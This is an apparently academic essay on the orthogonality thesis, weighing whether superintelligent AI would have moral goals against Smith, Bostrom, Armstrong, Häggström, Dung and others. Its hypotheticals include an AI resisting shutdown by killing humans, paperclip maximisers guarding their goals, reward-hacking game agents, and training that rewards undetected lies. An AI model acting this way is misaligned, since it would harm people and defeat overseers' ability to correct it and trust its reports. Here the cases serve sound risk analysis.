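Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no way of telling the time, he could notice that he had stopped caring about pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So his preferences may depend on a difference in how pain feels, not on the day of the week. To separate the two, Chappell imagines a machine that can give people any experience. Indy can choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, which the machine makes feel just as it would on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering,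 he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on who is right about this. Someone who chooses the Tuesday suffering may be as irrational as Chappell thinks, but he could have understood both options perfectly and predicted exactly how each would feel. Street's view would give the thesis extra support, because it implies that a coherent agent can want almost anything without violating any standard of reason. But someone who assumes that Smith is right can't also accept her view. Smith agrees that people with coherent desires can want very different things, but he thinks some of them can be criticized for what they want.

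### Does the reply work against Smith?

Bostrom's reply assumes that full rationality requires some faculty that an intelligent agent could lack. It is hard to find such a faculty in Smith's 2025 paper. Smith takes his two agential capacities from the Humean view he is criticising, and together they are very close to what Bostrom calls intelligence. He argues that an agent with only these two capacities, in their ideal form, has to want certain things. He doesn't add a sense of right and wrong or a special sensitivity to objective reasons.

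Bostrom can't answer Smith just by saying that Smith means something more than intelligence. If "impeccable" instrumental rationality means having Smith's two capacities in their ideal form, then Smith denies that an agent could have it without wanting both to help and not to interfere.

Parfit's original man illustrates the difference. Parfit criticises him for treating Tuesdays as special when they aren't. Smith could instead object that the man's Monday self endangers his Tuesday self by booking surgery so painful that on Tuesday he may be unable to think or act. This criticism appeals only to his capacities to know the world and realise his desires. It applies less to Indy, who stays calm throughout.

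Bostrom gives a better answer, though only in a parenthesis. He says an agent could be extremely intelligent, "even superintelligent", without having full instrumental rationality in every domain. A superintelligence only has to be much better than people, not fully rational like Smith's ideal agent.

First, its capacities have to be maximal, and being able to realise any realisable desire takes power as well as intelligence. A brilliant planner sealed in a box with no way to send messages can still plan just as well, but it can realise few of its desires.

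The capacities of Smith's ideal agent also have to be robust. We don't usually think a surgeon is less skilled because she drives home on icy roads and might injure her hands. But intelligence does involve some robustness. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021) quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent that believed every lie would do badly by this measure, because many environments contain liars. Legg and Hutter's test varies only the agent's surroundings, though, while Smith also asks what would happen if the agent itself had been slightly different, for example if yesterday it had wanted to deceive its later self. A paperclip maximiser could do well in every environment and still fail Smith's test, because a slightly different version of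 it would have ruined its own mind.

Smith calls this kind of success fragile, but he doesn't say that an agent with it is unintelligent or that its plans are bad. So an agent without the two desires could be extraordinarily skilled for as long as it exists, if its luck holds.

Smith's ideal differs most from intelligence in requiring that an ideal agent live among other ideal agents. If we moved an ideal agent into a world full of liars and thieves without changing anything in its mind, it would reason just as well but would no longer be ideal. So being ideal can't just be a matter of being at some point on Bostrom's intelligence axis. And because ordinary people aren't ideal, no AI system that shares a world with them is an ideal agent, however intelligent it is. Smith's claim that all ideal agents have the two desires therefore doesn't directly apply to such a system.

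Bostrom's original reply works better against Smith's 2024 paper, which defines ideal agents as those that robustly have and exercise maximal capacities to do what they have normative reason to do. A normative reason is a consideration that justifies an action, rather than a state of mind that merely explains it. The best agents know what reasons they have, want to act on them, and would do so in any circumstances. Magpies and sharks rank much lower because they can't understand reasoned criticism and so have no normative reasons. A machine that planned with superhuman skill but couldn't understand such criticism would seem to belong with them, below an ordinary adult. This ranking clearly isn't by intelligence, and Bostrom can say that the machine has impeccable instrumental rationality but lacks something else.

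The two papers are closer than this suggests, because Smith doesn't want his 2024 definition to settle what normative reasons are. A Humean can accept the definition and say that agents have reason to do whatever would satisfy their desires. Smith thinks we should choose between theories of reasons partly by comparing how robustly each theory's ideal agents use their capacities, which are again the capacities to know the world and realise desires. So in both papers his case against the Humean depends on robustness.

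### Does the thesis fail only at the limit?

If we ignore these differences and treat the most intelligent agents possible as ideal, then none of them wants only paperclips. The orthogonality thesis would then be false if it were about every level of intelligence.

Bostrom says only that "more or less any" level of intelligence can go with "more or less any" goal. Smith's exception would have to fall under the first "more or less", where it is small because it affects only one level out of a great many. It is too big for the second, because at the top level it would rule out every agent without the two desires, whatever else that agent wanted, and not just a few odd goals. Bostrom already accepts an exception at the other end of the scale, for complex goals in very unintelligent systems.

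It is less clear whether Bostrom had this kind of exception in mind. Müller and Cannon assume that "more or less" refers to paradoxes, such as goals that imply reducing one's own intelligence, and not to ethical limits. Smith's exception has features of both. It requires agents to have desires that look moral, but he argues for it on the grounds that an ideal agent that could want anything at all would be a contradiction.

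There may be no highest level of intelligence. If a more intelligent agent is always possible, then agents can approach the ideal but never reach it, and the orthogonality thesis would hold at every level an agent could actually have.

The more important question is how far below the limit the exception extends. If it covers only agents with maximal capacities, it probably doesn't cover anything people could build, since any machine has limited memory and time. If it covered every machine better than the best human scientists, "more or less" could not plausibly allow for it, and the thesis would fail in just the cases people worry about. Smith's derivation doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show whether nearly ideal agents nearly have the two desires.

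### Armstrong's argument that such agents could exist

Armstrong argues more directly that highly intelligent agents can have almost any goal. He admits that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". Much as Bostrom does, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. Smith's example of a mother who wants to believe that her son is innocent, whether or not he is, seems close to these exceptions, because satisfying her desire could require her to be worse at finding out the truth.

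Armstrong's argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that tries to get as much reward as possible. In theory, no other agent can do better by more than a limited amount, and the design works with any reward signal. So for any measurable goal, we can describe an extremely intelligent agent that pursues it, although no computer could run AIXI.

Armstrong therefore imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. The designer would use its vast intelligence to make this AI as effective as it could. If it succeeded, the AI would be a possible agent that was highly intelligent and had goal G. The designer itself couldn't exist, but the argument only needs the AI it designs to be possible.

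According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal G this would be bound to fail. They also have to say that a human society would fail to design such an AI even with a million years and huge resources, and that no form of training or evolution could produce one. They even have to say that a rich society strongly motivated to achieve G couldn't do so, since Armstrong counts the society as a kind of intelligent system. He thinks this last claim conflicts with everything we know about human nature.

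A designer doesn't need to share the goal of what it designs. This answers the objection that all highly intelligent agents want to help, so such an intelligent designer couldn't have goal G. In a note about the human society, Armstrong imagines a powerful being that promises people great rewards if they design an AI with goal G and threatens to destroy them if they fail. It also promises that nobody will ever use the design. Even kind people would then have a strong reason to work out how to build a ruthless machine.

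Smith can accept all of this. Armstrong's designer produces an AI that is effective at achieving G, and an effective agent can still be fragile in Smith's sense. Another of Armstrong's examples is harder for Smith: a supercomputer outside the universe that calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. Nobody inside the universe could damage this computer. Smith could reply that it is safe only because of where it is, and that its obedient agent is as vulnerable as anyone else. But this objection is again about robustness, and wouldn't show that the computer was less intelligent than it seemed.

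Armstrong's argument counts against the bridge premise, not against Smith's derivation. If every agent above some level of intelligence has to want to help, something must stop every attempt to build one that doesn't. Armstrong is more cautious about AI systems that people could actually build, and says his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely for them but don't prove it.

### Does the argument for AI risk use two kinds of intelligence?

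Even if the orthogonality thesis is true of the kind of intelligence Bostrom defines, it may not be true of the kind that would make AI dangerous. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI confuses these two kinds. In the premise that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, they say, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but to a greater degree. In the other premise, the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They think that each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

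They then try using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think this was a waste of a life, and a being with much more of the same kind of intelligence should be able to do this too.

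If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes doubtful. Programs that play chess and Go far better than any human are not a threat to humanity, because they never consider anything outside the game. Müller and Cannon imagine a much more advanced Go program that does. It realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They think it would be arbitrary to say that a program could work this out but could not realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep promises than to break them.

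Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals, and thinks it might sometimes do so, but he doesn't expect reflection to change them very often. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems needs some standard for deciding which goal is better, and its standard is still the number of paperclips. It will usually keep its goal, because changing it would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

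There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maximiser will probably agree and rewrite its goal, but it will do so for the sake of the paperclips.

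Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon's question about the Go program is ambiguous. The program can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but its answer depends on what "bad" means. If it means winning fewer games, the program is right to conclude that killing everyone isn't bad in itself. If it means causing more suffering than pleasure, the program may well conclude that killing everyone would be bad, but it has no reason to care, because its only goal is to win.

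This seems to answer the charge that the argument for AI risk has to switch between two senses of intelligence. A program can understand human ethics, and use this understanding to predict what people will do, without having ethical goals. The reply doesn't show that no goals are better than others, and Häggström admits that it would fail if there were an objectively true morality, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and if any such agent that discovered it would have to act on it. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but doesn't think anyone can rule it out. He also concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what is in dispute.

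Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that there are possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. We can think of an AI's final goal as moving through a space of possible goals whenever the AI revises it. The goal could settle almost anywhere in that space if the orthogonality thesis is right, but perhaps in only one place if the Tall Order is right. A set of goals like those of Smith's ideal agents would be in between, since these agents share two desires but can differ in everything else they want.

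But Smith's theory doesn't imply that an intelligent agent's goals would move in that direction. If he is right, there are moral facts, and a superintelligence could presumably discover them by following his argument, but he doesn't claim that it would then have to act on them. In the 2024 paper, Smith gives ideal agents a capacity for self-control because an agent can believe that it has most reason to do one thing and still want more to do another. A paperclip maximiser could therefore agree with every step of Smith's derivation, conclude that it has reason to leave people alone, and go on making paperclips.

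## When does a standard of rationality predict what an agent will do?

Smith's derivation, if correct, shows that a fully rational agent would want to leave people alone. Whether a particular superintelligence will do so depends on whether it meets that standard, and being more rational than anyone alive doesn't guarantee that it does. Similarly, nobody can work out from a tax code alone how much tax people will actually pay.

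Defenders of orthogonality can make the same mistake with a different ideal. They imagine an agent that pursues its goal perfectly and expect any highly capable machine to act as it would. A perfect paperclip maximiser, for example, would usually protect its goal from change. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes the defenders as reasoning that a superintelligence can be motivated only by what contributes to the goals it already has. This is true of the perfect goal-pursuer by definition, but a real machine might be brilliant at engineering and do little to protect its goals. Bostrom himself remarks that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift.

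Bostrom gives a reason to expect capable machines to resemble his ideal in some ways. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it reach its goals, such as staying in existence, and so more likely to do it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly argues that the strength of such predictions depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

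Bostrom also says that he focuses on instrumental rationality because it is the most relevant concept for working out what a system would do. He warns that questions about whether a system's behaviour is justified shouldn't make us overlook systems that are very powerful even though their behaviour isn't justified. This seems right, but if standards of rationality only describe how agents ought to be, it is puzzling that any of them should help us predict what agents will do.

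### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, someone traces the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, someone who knows the program follows its instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. By 1971, the best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent's best hope is the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as if it had beliefs and desires, working out the most rational move, and expecting the computer to make it.

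This method assumes that the computer works as its designers intended and that their design is close to optimal. It also requires knowing the computer's goals and information. Dennett uses "rationality" to mean only that a system has the best design for some goal, so assuming that a computer is rational doesn't reveal what its goal is. The opponent knows that the computer is trying to win because people built it to play chess.

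Dennett thinks the method is useful when there is reason to believe a system is well designed. He imagines travelling to a distant planet and finding strange things that move about and multiply. If natural selection has shaped them, they will usually respond to common events in ways that help their species survive. A visitor could work out which dangers they face and what they need, and then predict their behaviour by supposing they want to meet those needs, without assuming they share any human tastes or feelings.

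Dennett predicts that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He allows for a few who mishear, make a slip or refuse to cooperate. He bases the prediction on mathematicians being well enough designed to get the answer right and to want to get it right. The truth of the equation alone wouldn't be enough, since a thousand two-year-olds would do much worse.

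Someone who notices that a chess program always gives up its queen too easily can exploit this flaw, but only by predicting a move other than the most rational one. As such exceptions pile up, predicting from rationality becomes more cumbersome, and the opponent eventually goes back to the design stance. People therefore have to find out for each system how well an ideal of rationality predicts its behaviour.

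### Why a good memory forgets

The psychologist John Anderson turned this way of predicting into a method for studying the human mind, which he called rational analysis. Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, begins with the principle that the cognitive system always works to make behaviour as well adapted as possible. A researcher then follows six steps:

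1. State the system's goals precisely.
2. Describe the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Make as few assumptions as possible about the costs of computation.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given all this.
5. Compare the result with experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, try again.

Anderson applies this method to human memory, which looks like a poor candidate because people forget so much. He compares memory to a library's search system, which has to predict which items a user needs. Let *p* be the probability that a memory is the one a person needs, *M* the loss from missing the right memory, and *R* the loss from retrieving a useless one. The best policy is to try the most probable memories first and stop when *pM* < (1 − *p*)*R*. If *M* is nine times *R*, the search should stop once the next memory has less than a 10% chance of being needed.

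Anderson then needed to know how the chance of needing a memory changes over time. Nobody could follow people around to record every fact they use, so he borrowed a mathematical model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity and most become less popular as they age. From this model he derived how memory improves with practice and, quite accurately, how people forget. A perfect agent with unlimited time would never forget anything, so an ideal that ignored time and effort would have predicted the wrong behaviour. In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, Anderson (1991) describes cognition as maximising what a person can expect to gain from thinking, minus the mental effort it takes.

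Anderson treats his principle as an empirical hypothesis, to be judged by how well theories based on it predict behaviour. He doesn't base it on evolution, because evolution often fails to optimise. The sixth step is risky because a researcher who can keep changing the assumed goals and costs may be able to make almost any behaviour look optimal. Anderson limits this risk by making assumptions largely about the world outside the head, which other people can check. The prediction that a superintelligence will be moral because it will be rational can't be tested this way unless whoever makes it also says what in the machine's environment would make it moral.

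### Can one theory guide, assess and predict?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that the gap between ideals and forecasts also arises within decision theory. People use the same mathematics to make choices, to criticise them and to predict them, but he thinks no single version of the theory can do all three. Buchak (2009), in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, explains that the shared mathematics is only a core. To use it, people must first say what preferences are, when two outcomes count as the same, and how a person's choices at different times should fit together. Bermúdez thinks that answers suited to one use are unsuited to the others.

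His discussion of outcomes uses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving everyone, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most preferred the certain option. They also chose between losing 400 lives for certain and taking a one-third chance of losing none, with a two-thirds chance of losing all 600. This time most preferred the gamble, although the options were the same. A theory for assessing people should presumably treat "200 saved" and "400 lost" as one outcome, so that it counts the change of preference as a mistake, but a theory that does this can't predict the change.

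Choices over time raise a similar problem. Suppose a woman wants to go to a bar without drinking, but knows that she will want a drink once she is there. According to one theory, she should stay at home. According to another, she should go and stick to her decision not to drink. The second theory is a good way to assess her as a single person with a past and a future, but it gives her little guidance at the bar, where her past decision may no longer move her. Bermúdez draws the general lesson in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory* that making a theory more realistic in one dimension may make it less realistic in another.

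Bermúdez goes further and concludes that decision theory can't do any of the three jobs, because each depends on the others. Buchak finds this less convincing. If a theory for assessing choices can use facts that the person choosing doesn't have, then assessing and guiding are partly separate, and a theory might do one without the other. Her more modest position is enough to block the inference from Smith's ideal to a prediction of what a machine will do, because the ideal could be a good standard for assessing the machine but useless for predicting its behavior.

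### Three conditions

In the cases where an ideal did predict behaviour, something had already pushed the system towards it. Programmers improved the chess computer until it won, and natural selection shaped Dennett's aliens. So it is reasonable to predict that agents will meet a standard when three conditions hold:

1. Some process selects for what the standard describes, and not merely for something that often accompanies it.
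2. Violating the standard is costly in the situations the agents actually meet.
3. The process can correct violations. It has better alternatives to choose from, it receives accurate feedback, and the improvements last.

Each condition can fail. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues review how thinking, learning, growing up, markets, culture and evolution can each make agents behave well, and how each can go wrong. One common problem is what they call proxy failure. For example, the brain's dopamine system reinforces behaviour that tends to be good for the organism, but it can also reinforce a ruinous addiction. The first condition holds only roughly in this case, because the system selects for a signal of what is good.

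The second condition explains why agents can be excellent in one setting and poor in another. In their first year, infants lose their sensitivity to differences between speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. This has almost no effect on them while everyone around them speaks that language, and becomes a disadvantage only when they try to learn another one. An ideal listener would hear all the differences, but the child needed only some of them to understand the people nearby.

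For the third condition, Bhui and colleagues distinguish "kind" environments, where feedback is complete, prompt and unbiased, from "wicked" ones, where it is late, partial or misleading. A person who burns a hand on a stove may avoid all stoves from then on and never learn that most are safe. Natural selection works only if individuals differ, the differences are heritable, and some of them help with survival or reproduction. Markets can fail to drive out irrational traders, despite what economists used to argue, because a trader who correctly bets against an absurdly high price can run out of money before the price falls.

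Agents can also meet a standard of rationality when these conditions don't hold. When the price of bread rises, people on average buy less of it, as economic theory predicts for rational buyers. Bhui and colleagues point out that this would happen even if people shopped at random, because the same money buys less bread. A forecast based on rationality can therefore come true without anyone being rational, so its success is weak evidence about what the agents want.

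This matters for AI because training acts on what a system does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that we should expect AI systems to have motivations that lead them to behave in ways that get those motivations selected. But many motivations can lead to the same behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post on this proposal, stresses that systems with identical behaviour in training can behave in radically different ways once deployed. It adds that the proposal leaves out the effects of a system's own reflection, which might change what it wants. So even when all three conditions hold, they justify predictions mainly about situations like those in which selection took place.

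### Effective means, Tuesdays and other people

The standard of taking effective means to one's ends meets these conditions well. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a numerical reward for what it does and adjusts to get more of it. A system that chooses poor means gets less reward, and training can correct this over many attempts. Dung notes that developers can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward. One exception is a reward that comes too rarely, in which case the third condition fails.

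The same method also shows which goal the means will serve. Dung describes video game programs that scored points by moving in circles for ever instead of playing the game as intended. They were very effective at getting the reward, but the reward did not quite match what their designers wanted. An observer who assumed that the programs were trying to finish the game would have predicted their behaviour badly.

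So there is good reason to expect highly trained systems to be effective at tasks like those they trained on, but less reason to expect them to pursue goals perfectly in every situation. If a system never had the chance to seize a power station during training, for example, then training can't have rewarded or punished it for how well it did so. It may still do this well, because planning skill often carries over to new situations, but that is a further claim about how the system generalises. Dung also leaves open whether the ability to solve a wide range of real-world problems can come from just any reward, and whether his argument extends to systems trained in other ways.

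A prediction about what an agent will do can succeed for reasons that have little to do with rationality. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Evolution would probably eliminate a creature if this indifference led it to get burned on Tuesdays, so we can safely predict that wild animals won't behave this way, even if Street is right that the indifference isn't irrational. But evolution would act only on the injuries. A creature that didn't mind Tuesday's pain for its own sake, but avoided burns because they would still hurt on Wednesday, might survive as well as any other.

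How a trained machine will behave depends on what its training measures. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot and records damage to parcels every day. A robot that throws parcels about on Tuesdays will lose reward, and training will probably correct it. If the recording system is always down on Tuesdays, training won't correct the robot, however intelligent it is. The robot might still handle parcels carefully on Tuesdays, because a rule that ignores the day is simpler to learn. The simplicity of that rule is a reason to predict the same care every day, and it doesn't depend on whether caring about Tuesdays is irrational.

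Smith's standard of not interfering with other agents meets the conditions least well. Violating it sets an agent back when other agents notice and can respond. A trader who cheats everyone in a small town will soon have no customers. But interfering with those who can't retaliate, such as animals and very young children, may do the agent no harm, and a lie that nobody discovers may even benefit the liar. Where people reward a system for answers they approve of, a false answer loses reward if they recognise it as false and gains reward if they believe it. This selects for not getting caught, which often but not always goes with honesty.

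A deeper mismatch is that Smith's ideal agent can't owe its success to luck, whereas selection acts on actual outcomes, so agents that were merely lucky survive too. Only a process that puts many slightly different agents through many different situations would tend to remove those that depend on luck. Even then, it would favour whatever made agents secure, which could be armour or secrecy rather than a desire not to interfere.

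*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a highly intelligent agent with a bizarre goal is logically possible. But it argues that selection among agents that compete and improve themselves would favour those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open. If such agents converge on any goal, the paper argues, it will be increasing intelligence itself rather than human morality or making paperclips. This is at least the right kind of argument for a forecast, because it identifies a process that would select some goals over others, but it doesn't support a forecast that the agents will help anyone.

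### If moral judgement motivates

Some philosophers, called moral internalists, think that moral judgements are different because making one already involves being motivated by it. In the strong version that Dung states, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. This would supply the last step in Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order", because a superintelligence that discovered the moral truth would be motivated to act on it. Dung points out that internalism is fairly popular, and so is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

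Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. He gives the example of an amoralist professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is sincerely making a moral judgement when she says "I ought to keep my promise". Perhaps she means only that other people consider it right to keep the promise, or perhaps she lacks the concept of moral obligation.

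A superintelligence could be like the professor. If it says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement. As Dung says, "This is not comforting." Internalism gives people a reason to describe the machine differently, but not to expect different behaviour from it.

An internalist could answer that a machine unable to make sincere moral judgements must lack some moral knowledge, so it can't be a superintelligence that knows all the moral truths. This may be correct, but it leaves open whether a machine that outperforms humans at science and strategy would have this knowledge, and the definition of moral judgement can't settle that question. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but other motives can outweigh them.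 A superintelligence might not be normal or rational in the relevant way, or it might want to make paperclips more than it wants to do what it judges to be right.

### Would a superintelligence be only instrumentally rational?

The 2023 blog post that compared Parfit's man with a being ten million times smarter than von Neumann argues that a machine is unlikely to become brilliant at reaching its goals without getting any better at judging them, though this is possible in theory. In its view, the most dangerous AI systems would be those that became generally intelligent. Expecting such a system to reason well about everything except what is worth pursuing would be like expecting it to reason well about everything except black holes.

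The post compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A machine that took over the world would need to know calculus, which no one can see or touch. If it can discover truths of that sort, the post argues, it should also be able to discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The post adds that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet gave them a general ability to reason that lets them recognise Future-Tuesday indifference as irrational. It also argues that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is weak evidence that such a machine is possible, since people can also imagine a brilliant being who rejects the theory of evolution. The post puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at only about 50%.

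This argument has some force, because abilities do spread beyond the tasks that selected for them. Humans can prove theorems about prime numbers, though doing so didn't help our ancestors survive. So even if nothing in training rewarded a system for finding moral truths, it might still learn to find them. Dung discusses a related suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, developers might be unable to remove the second ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging the first.

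But the comparison with mathematics gives weaker support to the step the post's argument requires, from discovering that pleasure is good to wanting there to be more of it. A machine with false beliefs about calculus has a reason to correct them whatever its goals are, because its bridges will fall down, but it can build bridges that stand without caring about anyone's pain. Dung answers Railton much as Häggström answered Müller and Cannon, by arguing that a machine can understand morality without having moral goals.

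To support this step, the post says that someone strongly motivated to make paperclips would change once they had experienced pleasure and seen that it was better. This may be true of humans, whose desires often change with experience. Dung suggests AI systems may differ, because training could fix their final goals by a process separate from their reasoning. He thinks some human goals, such as the basic drives for food and oxygen, don't respond to reflection either.

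The post replies to the example of intelligent psychopaths by arguing that it takes a complex argument to recognise that one should care about others. Even people who understand the argument may be too weak-willed to act on it, according to the post, but fully rational AI systems would not be. Fully rational systems are probably not weak-willed by definition, but the reply assumes that a very intelligent machine would be fully rational, which is what the post set out to show.

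### Building machines to meet a standard

An ideal can also predict behaviour because people build something to match it. A clock from a good clockmaker will probably be right, even though metal has no natural tendency to tell the time. For the same reason, Bostrom counts competent designers among the grounds for predicting what a superintelligence will do, even before it exists.

Some philosophers want designers to aim at more than skill in reaching goals. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism that if machines pursue fixed objectives, people may, like King Midas, get exactly what they asked for and regret it. Russell proposes machines that try to find out what people want and remain uncertain about it, which gives them an incentive to ask for guidance and let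 people switch them off. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement, but they object that people sometimes want bad things. They would like machines to judge for themselves which ends are good, by responding to normative reasons.

Wright and Sparks also say that a machine that doesn't do what it has good reason to do isn't really intelligent. As a definition, this has the same limit as internalism, since a machine that failed the test could be just as powerful even if we didn't call it intelligent. Their proposal is more useful as a goal for engineers. Developers would then select for machines that respond to reasons, and they would need a way to tell when a machine had failed to do so, which is difficult where people disagree about what the reasons are.

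Smith's desire that all agents have agential capacities is a more definite target, and some researchers have tried to give AI systems a similar objective. They aim to increase other agents' "empowerment", which is roughly how much difference an agent's choice of actions can make to what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A person who can reach only two rooms has one bit of empowerment, and a person who can reach four has two bits. Unlike Russell's machines, an assistant with this objective could help people without first working out what they want. For example, it would have a reason to clear a blocked corridor even if it didn't know which room the person wanted to visit.

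Empowerment leaves out part of what Smith has in mind. One of his two capacities is knowing what the world is like, and four open doors may not help a person get what she wants if she has false beliefs about what lies behind them. If the objective covers only the person the assistant serves, the assistant could also clear her corridor by blocking someone else's. Adding up everyone's empowerment would discourage this, but the assistant might then trap one person to free two others, which Smith's desire not to interfere counts against. Designers could add a separate penalty for the assistant's own interference. If that worked, people could predict that the assistant would leave them alone, but their prediction would depend on how the designers had trained it, and the designers could have trained an equally capable machine to lock the doors.

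## Does becoming more rational bring an agent closer to the ideal agent's desires?

People may never build an ideal agent, but they could build systems that come closer and closer to one. Even if ideal agents want to help and not to interfere, expecting a nearly ideal agent to want almost the same things, or to want them almost as strongly, assumes that there is a good way to measure how close an agent is to the ideal and that both desires grow as it gets closer.

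### Smith's ranking of agents

Smith's 2024 paper ranks agents, with ideal agents at the top. The lowest are creatures, perhaps including some insects, whose behaviour is only just complex enough to explain by desires and beliefs about means. Animals such as magpies pursue what they want with some skill but rank below agents that have normative reasons.

An agent with normative reasons can fall short of the ideal in several ways. It may lack skills, know too little about its reasons or about how to achieve its ends, or choose badly among the means it knows. It may also avoid these faults only by luck. These failings don't always occur together. A new lifeguard may know exactly what she has reason to do but swim too slowly to do it, while a gifted swindler has the skill but ignores his reasons.

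So a system can far exceed everyone on one dimension and lack another entirely. If a superhuman planner can't understand reasoned criticism, doubling its planning skill won't give it normative reasons. Smith says that sensitivity to normative reasons mainly determines an agent's rank, but he gives no formula for weighing it against skill or luck. He doesn't need one, because ideal agents are best on every dimension. But someone who wants to predict the desires of a machine that is ideal on only some dimensions has to specify which ones.

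### Measuring rationality from the bottom and from the top

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires. Philosophers had often assumed, usually without saying so, that it must do everything its beliefs and desires make appropriate. Cherniak objects that nobody could meet this condition. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to see everything useful that follows from them. But when Cherniak was writing, many people who accepted the axioms had wanted all their lives to know whether the axioms implied Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), and we don't conclude from this that they never believed the axioms.

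Cherniak calls this limitation the "finitary predicament". He thinks a creature would still be in it even with the resources of a galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe.

Requiring no rationality at all would be just as bad. Suppose a man believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that he will drown if the dam breaks. If he could believe all this, want to live, and still be no more likely to flee than to do anything else, we could not use his beliefs to predict what he will do. Cherniak's minimal condition therefore requires an agent to attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. The agent must also not attempt too many inappropriate actions, since even a creature that moved at random would sometimes do something appropriate.

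A minimally rational agent doesn't have to make any particular inference, except perhaps a few obvious ones. Cherniak adds in *Feasible Inferences* that very little of what we know about which inferences humans find feasible can be shown in advance to hold for all agents. Two minimally rational agents might therefore be good at very different things.

Cherniak thinks agents ought to make all the useful inferences that are feasible for them, a standard between the minimal and the ideal. He thinks it would be irrational for a limited agent even to try to meet the ideal standard, because the agent has better uses for its time. For example, someone who refused to leave a burning house before checking all their beliefs for consistency would be imitating an ideal reasoner in one respect, but would die in the fire.

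Other philosophers measure how far a thinker falls short of the ideal. Jackson's *Settling the Unsettled* describes how Julia Staffel does this in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*. Staffel's ideal thinker has degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability. Suppose Ann is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She is incoherent, because the two should add up to 100%. Staffel considers several measures of incoherence. One adds up the changes needed to reach the nearest coherent pair, which for Ann come to 20 percentage points. Another takes the largest single change, which could be as small as 10 points if Ann lowered both to 50%.

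Incoherence can cost Ann money. If she is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't, and her confidence sets the prices she will pay, she will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Bets that together guarantee a loss are called a "Dutch book". If she lowers both confidence levels to 55%, she loses 10p instead of 20p. So Ann benefits from every step towards coherence, even if she never becomes fully coherent.

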